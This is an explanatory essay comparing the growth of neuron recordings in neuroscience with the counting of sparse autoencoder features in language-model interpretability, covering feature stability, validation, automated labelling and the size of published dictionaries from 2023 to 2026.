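D is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variance, and 10 if ten patterns share it equally. Three patterns with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a D of 36/18, or 2.

The physicist Surya Ganguli and his collaborators developed a theory that uses dimensionality to predict how many neurons an experiment needs to record. A simple task can produce only a few patterns of neural activity, and most neurons take part in several of them, so a modest sample of neurons is enough to recover every pattern. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* (2017) describes a test on 109 neurons from a monkey that reached for a single target 147 times. Subsets of the data gave results similar to those from the full dataset. Urai and colleagues give a similar example from monkey visual cortex, where the largest pattern alone predicted the animal's choice almost as well as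 the full recording.

A recording can never show more patterns than it has neurons, and a task with few conditions limits the number further. Stringer and Pachitariu suspect that this is why earlier studies found so few. Large recordings from the mouse visual cortex show many more, whose variances shrink gradually according to a power law, with no obvious point at which to stop counting. Researchers have found similarly high dimensionality in the cerebellum and in the visual cortex of monkeys. If a few patterns accounted for most brain activity, much of the growth in neuron counts would have been unnecessary.

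A simple example shows how a small sample can mislead. Suppose the second pattern has half the variance of the first, the third has a third of the variance of the first, and so on. The first ten patterns account for 56% of the variance among 100 patterns, 39% among 1,000, and 30% among 10,000. By the formula above, D rises from about 16 to about 58 as the number of patterns goes from 100 to 10,000. Someone with a small recording could reasonably conclude that ten patterns describe most of the activity, when a larger recording would show that they leave most of it out.

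Low dimensionality is not always the result of a small sample, however. The activity of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, has a linear dimensionality of about six whatever the animal is doing. Their joint patterns also keep the same structure in different environments and during sleep. This suggests that connections within the circuit produce the patterns, because a sleeping animal sees no changes in its surroundings that could produce them. Only simultaneous recording could show that the structure persists during sleep, because researchers can't use a sleeping rat's position to align cells recorded in separate sessions.

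Dimensionality may also affect what a brain can do. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports on a study that found most cortical neurons respond to several things. The study also proposes that areas with less selective neurons have higher-dimensional activity. Stefano Fusi, who helped lead it, argues that this makes the brain more flexible, because it can learn a new task from the same patterns of activity without changing them. He told the Zuckerman Institute at Columbia University that specialised neurons are exceptions. Hubel and Wiesel's method of finding what one cell responds to would give an incomplete answer for most other neurons.

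Large recordings also make it easier to see patterns that are not there. Stringer and Pachitariu give the example of sorting neurons by how soon each fires after a stimulus. The resulting plot always looks like an orderly sequence, even if every neuron fires at random. To find out whether the sequence is real, researchers have to check whether the same order appears in trials they did not use for the sorting, and few studies do this.

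### A microprocessor as a test

Neuroscientists generally cannot check whether an analysis explains a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied common neuroscience methods to something people do understand. They used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and a near-identical version from the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. This let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and record every transistor without noise.

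They began by disabling transistors one at a time. All three games still started after the loss of 1,565 of them, tested individually, and none started after the loss of 1,560 others. Each of the remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. These transistors perform small general operations that particular games happen to need, though a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that some were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

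Tuning curves were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five they present had a direct role in setting brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a method for inferring which parts influence others, found some real connections and missed others.

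Only one of the analyses used all the transistors at once. It reduced their activity to six patterns, some of which closely followed two important signals, the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But the analysis did not show that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a circuit that adds them, which is what an engineering student would mean by understanding the chip.

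Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods would not be enough to understand a brain, even with unlimited data. Kording had already predicted in 2011 that cheaper experiments would shift the main difficulty from collecting data to interpreting it. Interpreting data has been the main difficulty for interpretability researchers from the start.

The experiment has limits as a guide to brains, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge most of them. They ran only the start of each game, so the data missed much of what the chip can do. They did not design simple programs to isolate one operation, as a good experimenter would try to do with an animal. A transistor has three terminals, while a neuron has thousands of inputs, and brain areas may be more specialised than the parts of a chip. They used mostly standard methods, and newer ones might do better.

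Still, the result makes it hard to argue that neuroscience lacks only data. Better experiments on the chip would have required a guess about what to look for, such as a circuit that adds. The complete data were valuable, though, because the wiring diagram made the simulation possible.

### Animals whose whole brains researchers can record

Very small animals are a more natural test. With calcium imaging, researchers can record most of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the hydra, a tiny relative of jellyfish. *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers also have its wiring diagram. If recording too few neurons were the main obstacle to understanding, the worm's nervous system should be well understood by now.

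Urai and colleagues describe the results as both promising and cautionary. Researchers can predict a good deal of an animal's behaviour from its brain activity, but many neurons respond to several aspects of behaviour, often subtly, and much of the activity remains unexplained. Even recording every neuron leaves out the strengths of synapses, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

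Animals whose whole brains can be recorded could also help show how much recording more neurons adds to understanding. Urai and colleagues suggest taking a whole-brain recording, discarding neurons at random and checking which conclusions still hold. In a mouse, researchers can only compare one small fraction of the brain with a slightly larger one.

Urai and colleagues accept that much of this research is descriptive, that a list of every neuron and what it responds to would not explain a brain, and that many large studies do little to decide between theories of how circuits work. But they argue that older theories seemed successful partly because researchers tested them on neurons chosen for responding as expected. When experimenters recorded whatever neurons were near the probe, they found many that did not fit. On this view, large recordings have so far done more to show what theories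 must explain than to explain it. They expect more experiments that test specific hypotheses to follow.

Understanding seems to have grown far more slowly than neuron counts. The gains appear to have been largest where researchers had a question that required recording many cells, such as whether grid cells keep their patterns during sleep, or combined recordings with another kind of data.

Research on fruit flies, for example, has combined recordings with a wiring diagram. Recordings had identified neurons that track which way a fly is heading. The wiring diagram then showed that connections between two types of cell were offset by a precise amount. Researchers used that offset to build a model of how the circuit converts a direction relative to the fly's body into a direction relative to the world. Other laboratories can now look for the same calculation in rodents.

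## What should be counted when the subject is an artificial network

Interpretability researchers are in the same position as Jonas and Kording with their microprocessor. They can read every activation from the first day, whereas neuroscientists have spent seventy years increasing the number of neurons they can record. But interpretability researchers lack a way to divide the activations into meaningful parts. They need a different measure of progress, and most of the obvious candidates can increase without anyone understanding the network better.

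### Everything can be read

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah writes that he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is. Interpretability researchers often record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, the units don't fatigue, and a researcher who forgot to check something can return to the same unchanged units. Researchers can also read the network's weights, whereas a wiring diagram of a brain may not show how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or suppresses the next cell.

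Researchers can also switch off any unit to see what changes, and different laboratories can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, a widely studied image classifier, as a car detector. Neuroscientists can't share a neuron this way, because they lose access to it when the probe is removed or the animal dies.

Another advantage of image classifiers is that they apply the same detectors at every position in a picture, so many units are copies with identical weights. Olah puts the number of distinct units in InceptionV1's early layers at about 1,000, few enough for a patient team to study one by one, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

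Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 239,616 neuron-like units in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. That is dozens of times the number of neurons in the largest electrode recordings, and a program can read every unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. But this number depends only on the model's size, so training a model with twice as many units doubles the number of readable activations without anyone learning anything about the model.

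### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually count features instead. They find these with sparse autoencoders, whose equations appear in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The encoder turns x into a longer list, f, with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

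f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc is a detector for one feature. It multiplies the activations by its own weights and adds up the results, and the function σ then sets negative or small totals to zero. What remains is the strength with which each feature is active. The decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the original activations:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's strength and adds them together, along with a constant, b_dec. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

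L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, S(f) is a penalty that rises with the amount of feature activity, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Nobody specifies which concepts the program should look for.

Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8). The penalties for these two solutions are 7 and 5 if the penalty is the sum of the strengths, or 2 and 1 if it is the number of active features. Training favours the single feature in both cases. This is correct if the network really has one concept in that direction, but the loss does not measure whether it does.

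Penalizing the sum of the strengths also makes features too weak. With λ = 1, the best strength in this example is 4.5 instead of 5, because raising it further would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. Newer designs avoid this problem. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes only the number of features above their thresholds. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the JumpReLU design for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

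### Where the comparison with spike sorting fails

Spike sorting uses arithmetic similar to dictionary learning, since Kilosort4 also models a mixed signal as a sum of templates. But unlike a neuron, which exists whether or not a sorter detects it, a feature may be only a product of the dictionary. Features also have no refractory period, so a bad one can't be detected the way a badly sorted neuron can, by finding spikes that are too close together.

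The number of units that spike sorting yields depends mainly on the recording, whereas researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it. They can train one with 16,000 features or one with 65,000 on the same layer.

Features could still be as countable as neurons if every good dictionary contained the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be split into smaller meaningful parts). They and several other groups have tested whether sparse autoencoders find such a set.

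### Dictionary size

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The table shows four of them. For the last column, they replaced the layer's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 100% means the model predicted text as well as before, and 0% means it did as badly as when every activation in the layer is set to zero.

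| Features in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Squared error | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The dictionary doubled seven times from the first row to the last, but the number of features active on a typical token rose by only a quarter. The first doubling reduced the squared error by 18% and the last by 6%.

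Some of the extra features only subdivide old ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In an earlier study, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary replaced it with three features, for letters, digits and encoded characters. To separate such cases from real discoveries, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse had duplicated something already there.

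The smaller dictionary, with 768 features, was incomplete, but doubling its size did not double what it captured. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had directions unlike any in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Features of this kind tended to help. The other 879 mostly covered what the smaller dictionary already had.

Features in large dictionaries can often be split into simpler parts too. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler pieces. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, such as words that begin with a capital E. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they left out much of what makes each feature distinct.

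The preference for few active features favours features that combine concepts. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for every coloured shape, needs only one active at a time. With ten colours and ten shapes, the first approach would need 20 features and the second 100. The second dictionary would be five times as large for the same set of concepts.

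Sparsity can also damage a general feature. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but the autoencoder can build the general direction into the "lion" feature and leave the general feature inactive for that word. David Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and prove in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that it can lower the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction. If the two directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, full absorption reduces the sum of the strengths from 2 to about 1.4. The number of features stays the same, but "starts with L" no longer correctly describes the general one, and a researcher may not notice the exceptions.

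He and colleagues found that, when their autoencoders were applied to the outputs of the model's attention layers, a dictionary of 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less consistently than one of 16,000 with the same number of features active. They suspect that splitting and absorption explain this.

### Different features from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether dictionaries are unique. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one. A pair counted as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right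 angles.)

Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary for the same model.

They then trained nine dictionaries on the small model. About 35% of the features in each, or roughly 11,500, appeared in none of the other eight. Across all nine, that is more than 100,000 features, about three times as many as one dictionary holds. Many of these had convincing descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who pooled features across seeds could therefore keep raising the total by training again. The Allen Institute's total of neurons also rises with every session, but the neurons added are real cells.

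The most thorough reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of appearing in another autoencoder. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The overlap was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, probably in part because these autoencoders had fewer features.

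The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less than half as often, and many responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues compared deleting random sets of stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones, to make up for their lower activity. Deleting the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

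Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs shared a region of activation space, much as two pairs of axes with no axis in common can describe the same sheet of paper. They then reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a region, it may be better to count dimensions than features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

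A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard, since it allows an angle of 46 degrees between matched features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features matched by this rule mostly behave alike too. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, whereas a feature's activations had almost no correlation with those of its second-best match.

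However, the number of stable features depends heavily on the training settings. Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on another small Pythia model, using three seeds. When 64 features could be active at a time, about 5,260 of the 8,192 (64%) were stable across the seeds. Raising the limit to 128 reduced this to about 4,560 (56%), and raising it to 256 reduced it to about 280 (3%). In the last case most features had nearly stopped firing, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

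Older autoencoders that penalize the sum of the feature strengths are much more reproducible than TopK autoencoders. In one comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the older autoencoders' features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, but these autoencoders explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

Training on more data makes features more stable, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on fewer. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well long before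 its features become stable. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries will agree given enough data, provided that several conditions hold. One of these conditions, that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, is itself in doubt.

Researchers can estimate a feature's stability with little computation. Lim and colleagues built a classifier that uses six statistics from a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to be stable, the opposite of what the team had expected.

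### Features active on one input

A dictionary's size is the number of features available, but a given prompt uses only some of them. Li and Subramani's study of circuits, the sets of parts a model relies on for a task, shows how much these counts can differ. They used existing dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features each. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which two people meet and one gives something away, and must name the recipient. They compared each prompt with an altered version that had a different correct answer, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference.

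| What is counted in Gemma 2 2B | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Available in the 26 dictionaries | 425,984 |
| Active on a typical token, at about 100 per layer | about 2,600 |
| Scored for one example, because their activity differs between the two prompts | about 10,700 to 31,100 |
| In the top 10% of those scored | about 1,070 to 3,110 |
| In the top 10% for at least half of a task's examples (average task) | 226 |

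The features scored for one example make up only 2.5% to 7.3% of those available. Their number is higher than the count for a single token because a prompt has many tokens, and it depends on how the researcher alters the prompt. Counts of active features are therefore hard to compare between studies. They also partly reflect a training choice, since researchers set a target of about 100 active features per layer.

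On average, the 226 recurring features make up only about 17% of the important features in any one example, so they don't fully explain a task. In the task about the recipient, Li and Subramani removed all 256 recurring features and the model still answered every question correctly. When they instead removed each example's own top 10% of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence's template, while the features that pick out the name vary from one example to the next.

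Larger dictionaries did not fix this. When Li and Subramani used dictionaries with 65,000 features per layer, the number of available features rose fourfold to 1.7 million, but the share of important features that recurred stayed the same on two of the three tasks they tried and fell slightly on the third.

### Labelled features

A feature is more useful once somebody knows what it stands for, and language models now write most of the descriptions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, explain how these are usually tested. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, then uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. Paulo and Belrose tested features on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score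 0.5, and the average score was 0.72.

A feature can get a good interpretability score even when the network has not learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from a trained model. Even a random network reacts differently to different words, so a feature can respond to one word or spelling pattern that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same test on a random network as a routine control.

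Training with several seeds catches this problem better. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a randomly initialized GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds, though many still had good descriptions. In the trained model, a large share were stable.

A description of when a feature is active is also a poor guide to what the feature does. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and tried steering with them, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Another language model judged whether the text took up the feature's concept while still following the instructions and reading fluently. Autoencoders with better descriptions tended to steer better, but only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the one with better descriptions also steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared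 when the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's predictions.

### Validated features and false discoveries

A stricter count would include only features that have passed a test of what they represent or do. But with thousands of candidates, some will pass by chance. If a researcher checks 32,768 features for a link with positive or negative film reviews, using a test that unrelated features pass 5% of the time, about 1,640 will pass even if none has a real link.

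Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with decoys called knockoffs. Each feature gets an artificial partner that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the reviews. A classifier then tries to predict whether a review is positive from the features and decoys together. For each feature, W is the weight the classifier gives the feature minus the weight it gives the decoy, ignoring signs. A useless feature should lose to its decoy as often as it wins. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive ones are flukes, and the method picks the lowest threshold t for which

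(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features in one layer of a small Pythia model, and 129 passed. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys beat their features by the same margin.

Enkhbayar describes the other 383 as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a genuine feature for dates ought to fail a test about film reviews. The 10% limit is only approximate, because the decoys are generated as if activations followed a bell curve, while most features are zero most of the time. Passing shows that a feature carries information about the reviews, but not that the model uses it.

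The method still gives a defensible count for one question. A total for a whole dictionary would require a test for every concept, so the number of validated features will partly reflect how many tests people have run. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with cells that never fire during a session, but they can count a neuron without knowing what it does.

### The share of behaviour explained

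Instead of counting features, researchers can measure how much of the model's behaviour the features account for. The prediction recovered in the GPT-2 table is one such measure. Its maximum is 100%, and splitting a feature into three does not raise it unless the reconstruction improves.

However, the percentage depends on the baseline. The smallest dictionary recovers 91.5% when Leask and colleagues compare with a model whose activations are set to zero, but 87.6% when the activations are fixed at their averages. Results also vary between layers of the same model. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B missed 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at one of the later ones. Li and Subramani added the missing part back to keep the model behaving normally, but their feature counts don't include whatever that part contains.

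A high percentage also does not mean anyone understands the features, as the dictionaries of Ghosh and colleagues show. A better measure would keep only the features that recur across seeds and have passed a test, then record how much of the model's behaviour survives. Gerasimov and colleagues have done part of this by building a dictionary from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, but they did not require each feature to have a validated meaning.

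Progress on such a measure would look different from the neuron curve, because a percentage cannot keep doubling. The nearest equivalent to a doubling would be halving the unexplained part. In the GPT-2 experiments, the shortfall in prediction fell from 8.5% with the smallest dictionary to 2.0% with the largest, so it halved about twice while the dictionary doubled in size seven times.

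## How feature counts have grown since 2023

The largest published dictionary for a language model grew from 131,072 features in October 2023 to 33,554,432 in May 2024. That is eight doublings in 230 days, or one every 29 days. At the rate Stevenson and Kording measured for neurons, eight doublings would take 59 years. But no larger dictionary seems to have appeared in the two and a half years since, and the newest ones have fewer features than the one from 2023.

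### The jump of 2023 and 2024

The series starts with *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 neuron-like units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on its activations, but mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

At the time, many researchers doubted that the method would work on a large commercial model. The team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made getting it to work on one a major priority. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

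Many of these features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues define as not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 11.7 million live features, about four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times the size.

OpenAI's researchers largely solved this problem within weeks. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. They started each feature's detector pointing in the same direction as the feature, and they added a training term that made dead features model whatever the live ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features in their experiments died. Their dictionary has about 15 million live features,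 which makes it the larger of the two by that count, so the record for live features dates from June 2024.

### Many small dictionaries

Later projects mostly covered more layers instead of adding features to a single layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models. The dictionaries have more than 30 million features in total, but only about 75,000 each on average, and the largest has about a million. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the features probably overlap.

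*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 dictionaries trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Half have 32,768 features and half have 131,072, for a total of about 21 million. Such totals resemble neuron counts pooled over many recording sessions. A concept that persists through 30 layers can appear in 30 dictionaries and be counted 30 times.

The feature count from Anthropic's next large project is harder to compare with the earlier ones. *Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, introduced the cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the computation in part of a model instead of reconstructing its activations. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 30 million features, but these were spread over all of the model's layers.

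OpenAI also moved to a smaller dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used one with 2.1 million features, trained on a single layer of GPT-4o.

The dictionaries released for open models have stayed small. In their paper on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, He and colleagues compare their own dictionaries with several others, listing up to 256,000 features for Gemma Scope 2, Google's release for Gemma 3, and up to 80,000 for Qwen-Scope, a separate release for the Qwen models. Their list omits the million-feature dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope, so it may also understate the largest sizes in Gemma Scope 2.

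| Date | Model | Largest single dictionary | Total in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | One-layer test model | 131,072 | not stated |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million (11.7 million live) | 38.8 million |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million (15 million live) | about 17 million |
| August 2024 | Gemma 2 | 1 million | over 30 million |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 21 million |
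| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million, over all layers | not comparable |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3 | at least 256,000 | not stated |
| May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 80,000 | not stated |
| June 2026 | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 65,536 | about 9 million |

The last total comes from multiplying dictionary sizes by the number of layers and positions. It includes each dictionary only once, even where He and colleagues trained two versions.

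All the growth in the record happened in the first seven and a half months, so a line from the first row to today's record, which gives a doubling time of just under five months, is misleading. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the single dictionaries, leaving out the cross-layer transcoder, slopes downward, with the typical size halving every seven or eight months. As far as the published figures show, the release totals have not grown since May 2024 either. The record jumped and then plateaued, and neither part looks like the neuron curve.

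Companies may have larger unpublished dictionaries, but researchers outside them still use small ones. *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026), a study of how models select the language of their answers, used dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 features for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

### What moved the numbers

The jump happened mainly because two companies decided to pay for it. The computing power needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues measured how the training loss fell as they used more computing power, then used the trend to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. This is the standard way to plan a large language model, and it let them go from a one-layer model to a commercial one without much trial and error at full scale.

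Small laboratories could not have matched the work of Lieberum and colleagues, which took more than 20% of the computing power OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its main language model of 2020, and required storing about 20 million gigabytes of activations. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, storing the activations from one position in one layer for 8 billion tokens took about 100,000 gigabytes.

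Better training methods also mattered, but they cannot explain the plateau. If Anthropic's largest dictionary had the same share of dead features as OpenAI's, it would have about 31 million live ones. The methods for reducing dead features have been public since June 2024, and the companies have far more computing power now than they did then. Presumably they could have trained a larger dictionary and chose to spend the money elsewhere.

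One reason is that researchers can't follow a computation by studying a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues argue that working out a model's circuits requires dictionaries throughout the model, so they spent their budget on covering more layers. Another reason is that in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, whose interpretability group had carried out the GPT-4 project.

People also have to find the features they need. Spending five seconds on each of the 11.7 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Language models can describe the features, but checking those descriptions thoroughly used to be expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that having a model predict the activity of 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

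Cheaper models have since made it easy to describe every feature in a smaller dictionary. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe all 36,864 features of a dictionary for a small open model, SmolLM2. They then built a map that groups similar descriptions and lets people zoom in on one region at a time. They think the main bottleneck has moved from learning features to finding the interesting ones. Automatic labelling has therefore made large dictionaries easier to use, but there is little sign that it has increased feature counts.

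### What a larger dictionary explains

As in GPT-2, larger dictionaries generally reconstruct activations more accurately. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and one of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. With 32 times as many features, the unexplained part fell by almost three-quarters, from 21% to 5.5%. Some of that gain came from the larger dictionary's weaker sparsity penalty.

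Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to many dictionaries trained on GPT-4's activations:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary does not explain, n is the number of features, and k is the number active on each token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not contain n, so a larger dictionary does not reduce it. The table gives the results for k = 128.

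| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained variance | Part that more features could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 34% | 16% |
| 1 million | 28% | 10% |
| 16.8 million | 23% | 5% |
| 1.1 billion (extrapolated) | 20% | 2% |

Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 14% of the removable part, so halving that part takes four and a half doublings. The remaining 18% stays however large the dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor, but including it made their formula fit much better. They suggest that some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. Letting more features be active at once lowers the floor a little, but gives people more features to interpret on every token.

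The number of training examples is a separate limit. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that, for each dictionary size, explained variance levels off, after which more varied activations hardly help. Further gains require a larger dictionary as well.

A reconstruction can look nearly complete and still lose a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-feature dictionary, the model kept 98.2% of its predictive performance, measured against setting the activations to zero. That baseline is lenient, so they preferred to compare the altered model with models trained using less computing power. By that measure, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4.

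Larger models also need larger dictionaries. When Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, the bigger ones needed more features to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as features were added. Dictionaries would therefore have to grow with each new generation of larger models just to keep the error the same.

### Rare concepts

Many of the concepts a dictionary misses are uncommon. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They then checked elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature if it made up more than roughly one in N words of the training text, where N is the dictionary's number of live features.

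There is some evidence that larger dictionaries find real new features as well as splitting old ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, while a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that if a model's activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, then under certain conditions a growing dictionary should approximately recover more and more of them, starting with the most common.

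Nobody knows how many features there are to find, and the size of a dictionary does not reveal it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Neuroscientists, by contrast, know roughly how many neurons a mouse has, so they can estimate what fraction they have recorded.

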